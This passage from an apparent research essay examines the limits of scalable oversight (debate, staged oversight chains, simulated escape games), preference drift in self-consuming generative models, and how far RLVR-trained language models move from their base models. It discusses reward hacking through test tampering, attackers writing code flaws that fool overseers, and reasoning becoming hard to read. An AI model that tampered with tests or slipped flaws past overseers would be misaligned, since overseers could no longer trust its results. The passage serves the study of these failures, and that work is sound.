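The estimates get worse as the gap widens. Even the best one isn't reassuring, since a judge tossing a coin would get a single two-sided debate right half the time. The estimates are calculated from fitted curves rather than observed success rates, they rely on models available by April 2025, and role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. Still, the estimates agree with an earlier finding, summarized in *The Oversight Game* (2025), that weak language models can judge stronger ones in some conditions but fail when the gap is too large.

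The type of task matters as well as the gap. In the main debate experiment, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the programming game, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger attackers were better at writing flaws that worked. They were no better at hiding those flaws.

An obvious remedy is to close the gap in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. In one example from Engels and colleagues, the target is 500 points more capable than the first overseer. The game favours overseers, who would win about 76% of contests against an equally capable system. Their formula gives these results.

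| Number of stages | Chance of success at each stage | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 5 | 64% | 11% |
| 10 | 70% | 3% |

Smaller stages make each contest easier for the overseer, but in this setting the overseer's odds at any stage are never better than they would be against an equal, so using too many stages is worse than using one. A long chain would work only if the overseer almost always won at each stage. Gradual self-training worked best with a certain number of steps for a similar reason.

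Human correction can stop errors from accumulating only if people recognize them. If each round adds mistakes to another 1% of outputs and reviewers fix a tenth of all existing mistakes each round, the error rate settles at about 10%. But if reviewers can recognize only half of the new mistakes, the error rate they see settles at about 5%, while the mistakes they miss reach 25% of outputs after 50 rounds and keep growing.

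### When the judges change too

So far, the people judging have had fixed standards. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study what happens if those standards drift too. They cite research in which people who wrote with a biased AI assistant changed their opinions on the subject they were writing about. In their mathematical model, people choose among a generator's outputs, the next generator learns from those choices, and people's preferences then move slightly toward the average of what it produces.

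Without outside data, any output can take over, leading to a stable state in which the generator produces nothing else and people's preferences match it exactly. Which output takes over depends on which had a large enough advantage at the start. In an experiment with simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, cats took over instead. Preferences changed slowly in these runs, and varying that speed made little difference to the outcome, so repeated selection probably caused most of the effect.

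When real pictures made up 90% of each round's data, the classes stayed nearly equal from either starting point. Wei and colleagues prove that enough real data leads to the same outcome wherever the process starts. However, their proof relies on an extremely conservative bound. At the experiment's settings, it applies only if generated pictures make up less than about one ten-billionth of the data.

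Developers can get by with less real data if they choose it carefully. Wei and colleagues wanted to keep four classes above 8% each. When half of the data was generated and the real pictures were divided equally among all classes, all four fell below that level. When the real data included extra pictures of the classes at risk, all four stayed above it, even though two-thirds of the data was generated. But the researchers had to decide in advance which classes to protect. If a designer has to do the same for human values, Yudkowsky's worry is that they will leave out a value that matters.

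Changing preferences also make it harder to say whether people "still endorse" what a system does. In the mathematical model, people who end up with only aeroplanes are as satisfied as people who end up with only cats. Their approval shows that the process has finished, but it isn't evidence that either result is good.

A developer could instead consult people who have never seen the system's outputs, or compare the outputs with judgments that people recorded before training began. This avoids the drift but also prevents people's judgment from improving as they learn from the system. The Go players who thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake later considered it brilliant, and their later judgment was better. They had good reason to change their minds, because the rules of Go decided who won, whatever the players thought of the move.

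Researchers could look for the same difference in how people judge a system's medical advice. They could show one group the advice many times, show a second group the same advice with results from independent trials, and compare both groups' approval with that of a third group that has seen neither. If repeated exposure raises approval as much as the trial results do, approval is a poor guide to whether the advice is good. This test needs evidence that the system hasn't influenced and that people can understand. Such evidence may not exist when people have to decide on a plan whose effects will take decades to appear. They can still decide what the system may do without asking them, and which of its actions they must be able to reverse.

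## How far have current language models moved from human data, and with what effects?

Some developers no longer use an explicit anchor when they train language models to reason. They give the model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and reward correct answers. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). A KL penalty seems less necessary in RLVR because a program that checks answers makes fewer mistakes than a learned scorer.

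### What developers do with the KL penalty

In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong dropped the penalty. They argue that RLHF aims to change a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point, but that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning may move a long way, so the restriction is unnecessary. This explains why a penalty might hinder training, but doesn't show that moving so far is harmless. Their training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, from near 0% to 50% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. They list the gains from five changes to the usual method, but removing the penalty isn't among them, so we can't tell how much it helped.

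*UloRL* (2025) follows *DAPO* in omitting the penalty. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) also omitted it when they compared training algorithms in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, to avoid restricting what the model could learn.

NVIDIA and DeepSeek kept the small penalties mentioned earlier, with weights of 0.0001 and 0.001. In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's researchers argue that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to base models that haven't been fine-tuned. Their starting model could already write coherent reasoning, and they found that a small penalty kept its outputs varied and its training stable.

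Direct tests of the penalty have produced conflicting results. *APO* (2025) reports that a model for images and text reasoned better without the penalty for most of training, but then got worse while the penalized model kept improving. The penalized model also did better on general tests throughout training. Yue and colleagues found that adding a penalty of 0.001 hardly changed first-try accuracy but greatly reduced the number of problems the model could solve within 128 attempts. This is surprising because an anchor should help preserve the base model's range of solutions.

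Even where developers keep the penalty, it is far too weak to guarantee safety. When scores lie between 0 and 1, training can make an output at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times likelier, as derived earlier. With β = 0.001, that limit is about $10^{434}$. These training methods rescale the scores, so the formula applies only roughly, but no plausible rescaling would make the limit useful. At these weights, the penalty probably affects how smoothly the policy changes more than which policy training can produce.

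Most of these methods also limit how much a token's probability can change in one round of updates, usually to 20% in either direction. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 28% because the old one held back unlikely tokens that might lead to new solutions. A token's probability can then rise from 1% to about 1.28% in one round and to about 50% after 16 rounds. Because each round starts from the latest policy, the limit moves with the model and doesn't tie it to human data.

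All of these details come from teams that published their methods. *DAPO* objected in March 2025 that the developers of leading reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, had concealed key technical details. Outsiders can't calculate a model's KL divergence from its base model using its answers alone, because they also need the probabilities that both models assign to those answers.

### Does training reach solutions that the base model can't?

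Further training may let a model solve problems that its base model never could, or it may make the model more reliable on problems the base model could already solve. Researchers try to tell these two effects apart with *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it within 256 attempts.

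Yue and colleagues compared trained models with the base models they started from on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another run, training raised first-try accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but reduced the share solved within 256 attempts.

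The base models could reach correct answers by reasoning, not just by luck. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one answer had correct reasoning. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning.

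Training can raise a model's average success rate on the first try while reducing the number of problems it solves in many attempts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time. It averages 2% on the first try but solves about 99 problems within 256 attempts. Training raises its success rate to 90% on 60 problems and lowers it to 0.01% on the other 40. It now averages 54% on the first try but solves only about 61 problems within 256 attempts.

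#### Longer training

NVIDIA's ProRL trains a model for much longer, with a small KL penalty and regular replacement of the reference model. Its developers argue that training can greatly extend a model's reasoning in areas where the base model had little practice, according to *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, tested this claim with up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 per logic puzzle.

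Out of 3,404 questions, the later of two ProRL models solved 48 that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Of the 48 new questions, 39 were outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, including one about colouring graphs with 20 points, ProRL still beat its starting model at the largest number of attempts. Longer training therefore did enable the model to solve some new questions, as ProRL's developers claimed, but it lost more than three times as many as it gained. All the other trained models that Wu and colleagues compared also lost more questions than they gained, though two models with 14 billion parameters lost only 23 each.

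These comparisons don't measure distance from human data. ProRL's starting model had already learned from reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, so it wasn't a base model in the sense used here.

Some of the improvement in scores comes from models learning to format their answers correctly rather than to reason better. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* reports a gain of 54.8 percentage points on logic puzzles, but it also reports that the starting model often put its answers in the wrong format, even for simple arithmetic, and the checker rejected them. Correcting the format is a small change in behaviour that can raise a score a lot.

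#### How both sides can be right

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that training adds some new solutions but loses more old ones because it goes on too long. Training typically samples eight answers to each problem. If even one is correct, the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts, so more practice on it can't expand the set of problems the model can solve, but it still makes the model favour a few familiar solutions.

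In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the same problems. On two difficult sets of test problems, going from 5 passes to 20 raised average first-try accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

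Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. A model trained with GRPO, the most common method, learns nothing from these problems, because GRPO compares each answer's score with the group average and all the scores are equal. Their version makes the eight wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else, including correct answers. On difficult tests, the trained model solved a larger share of problems within 256 attempts than the starting model did.

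The next table includes their full method, which concentrates on these problems, and a result from *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026). Each pair of numbers shows success before and after training.

| Source | Training and test | First attempt | Within k attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | ProRL, hard graph colouring | 12% → 96% | 100% → 100% (k = 2,048) |
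| Wu and colleagues | ProRL, counting animals' legs | 4% → 28% | 40% → 30% (k = 1,024) |
| Chen and colleagues | GRPO, AIME 2025 | 7.4% → 10.8% | 53.3% → 46.7% (k = 256) |
| Chen and colleagues | Their method, AIME 2025 | 7.4% → 9.9% | 53.3% → 63.3% (k = 256) |
| Bangera and Gupta | OLMo-2-1B, school mathematics | 58.0% → 61.3% | 94.5% → 96.9% (k = 256) |

Chen and colleagues' method gained three problems out of 30 on AIME 2025. On their other three tests, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts stayed within half a percentage point of the starting model's. These results are good evidence that training needn't narrow a model's range, but weaker evidence that it extends the range much.

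Bangera and Gupta conclude that training only makes the model lead with solutions it already knew. Their figures fit this for most problems, since 94.5% were solvable at the start, but don't show why that share rose. They also trained simple detectors to spot reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, and these worked about equally well throughout the model's training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and interprets them as new abilities. This is compatible with the detector result, because a model could learn a new way to solve problems without getting better at representing mistakes.

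A more reliable way to extend a model's range is to train it on solutions from another source. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a model could barely solve or just failed to solve within 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then continued with reinforcement learning. Averaged over five starting models, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Yue and colleagues also found that learning from a stronger model's reasoning extended a model's range.

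#### New solutions from better steps

Whether training adds abilities depends partly on what counts as an ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving a model at steps it can already do lets it reach long solutions it couldn't reach before.

For example, suppose a solution needs 100 correct steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, so after 256 failures we would probably conclude that the model can't solve the problem. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the model succeeds in 37% of attempts. As with the earlier plan of 1,000 ordinary choices, the complete solution is new even though the model could usually get each step right before training.

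A model may improve greatly on problems it sometimes solves while diverging little from the base model. If the base model gets one answer in 256 right, a policy that samples only from those correct answers has a KL divergence from it of ln 256, or 5.5 nats. At one in 16,384, the divergence is 9.7 nats. If Yue and colleagues are right about most problems, then where a program can check the answers, a fairly tight anchor could allow much of the improvement that training now brings.

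We can't tell from the tests whether the same is true of transformative outcomes, which may be much rarer. A model that fails a problem 8,192 times could still have a success rate of nearly 0.04% on it. A plan with a base probability of one in a million would almost never appear in that many attempts.

### Does training stay close by itself?

A model may stay fairly close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. It compared reinforcement learning, using only a success-or-failure score, with fine-tuning on answers from outside the model. At equal performance on the new task, the model trained by reinforcement learning retained more of its earlier abilities.

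Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own outputs, so each step makes some of the things it already does more likely. Training on outside answers can instead pull the model toward something it would rarely have written. To test this, they sampled answers from the model and fine-tuned it on the correct ones, without penalizing the wrong ones, and this method behaved like reinforcement learning. A method that used both good and bad answers from outside behaved like ordinary fine-tuning.

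They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure score ends at the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, among all policies that always succeed. This policy is the starting model conditioned on success. If the starting model succeeds with probability p, every successful output becomes 1/p times as likely, so the policy is also a quantilizer with q = p, and Taylor's limit on hidden harm applies. In this ideal case, training would stay anchored to the starting model even without a KL penalty.

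In the ideal case, conditioning keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, but Chen and colleagues found that real training increasingly favours some of them and loses others. Neural networks also don't generally satisfy the proof's assumption that mixing any two possible policies gives another possible policy.

Shenfeld and colleagues show only that reinforcement learning moves a model less than fine-tuning on outside answers does. It can still move the model a long way in total, so their result is compatible with that of *DAPO*, which dropped the penalty because reasoning models move so far. *DAPO* allowed answers of up to 20,480 tokens, so even a very small divergence per token could add up to a large total.

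### Forgetting, sameness and gibberish

The clearest measured effect of moving away from the starting model is forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that how far a model diverged from the starting model on the new task predicted how much it forgot. Divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of digits, and 71% in language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites the 96% figure but omits that it comes from the digit experiment.

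The best predictor was $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, the same reversed divergence that Cornelisse and colleagues used to anchor their simulated cars. It increases mainly when a model stops doing things it used to do, so it is a natural measure of forgetting but is poor at detecting rare new behaviour.

Training can also make a model's answers more alike while its wording becomes more varied. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of many math problems. ProRL's accuracy averaged 65.4%, up from 54.5% for its starting model. The entropy of its final answers, a measure of how varied they were, fell from 1.30 to 0.66, but the average entropy of its individual word choices rose from 0.44 to 0.52. This could mislead a reviewer who asks the same question several times and treats disagreement as a warning, because the model may give the same wrong answer every time with a differently worded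 argument.

Readable reasoning is useful for oversight, but a reward for correct final answers does little to preserve it. *DAPO* reports that very long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words. The usual training method gives every answer the same weight, so each token in a 20,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as a token in a 2,000-token answer. Training therefore did little to discourage nonsense in long answers. *DAPO* instead gave every token equal weight, which made training more stable. This is evidence that reasoning can become harder to read under RLVR, but not that models learn to hide what they are doing.

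Wu and colleagues also measured how well ProRL and its starting model could predict reasoning written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On 2024 AIME problems that neither could solve, ProRL gave each token in Claude's reasoning about 40% less probability on average than its starting model did. On a set of Olympiad problems that only ProRL could solve, ProRL predicted Claude's reasoning better. Training seems to have moved ProRL toward some ways of reasoning and away from others. Because an AI system wrote the reasoning, these results don't show whether ProRL became less like people.

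### Is distance the cause?

If newer models misbehave more often than older ones, distance from human data may not be the reason. Newer models are also more capable, and developers let them do more on their own. A model that can run commands for hours has more chances to do something unauthorized than one that only answers questions, even if both are equally close to their base models.

Shenfeld and colleagues' digit experiment separates distance from ability better than such comparisons do. The model had to say whether a digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one, so many policies could get every answer right. The researchers calculated which of these policies was closest to the starting model and fine-tuned a model on its answers. This model forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Another model, fine-tuned on the outputs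 of the model trained by reinforcement learning, forgot roughly as much as that model did. Both results suggest that forgetting depends on which policy a model learns, whatever the training method.

Researchers could use the same design to study deception or cheating. They would train several models to equal ability at different distances from a base model, give them identical tools and permissions, and count how often each one cheats. They would also need to vary the scorer, because the direction a model moves matters as well as the distance.

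A model that has moved further from human data can be safer than one that has stayed closer. Suppose a base model, given a hard programming task, writes a correct program once in 1,000 attempts and tampers with the tests once in 100, and both get full marks. The policy closest to the base model that always gets full marks keeps this 1-to-10 ratio, so it cheats 91% of the time, and its divergence from the base model is 4.5 nats. If the tests were secure, the closest successful policy would always write a correct program, and its divergence would be 6.9 nats.
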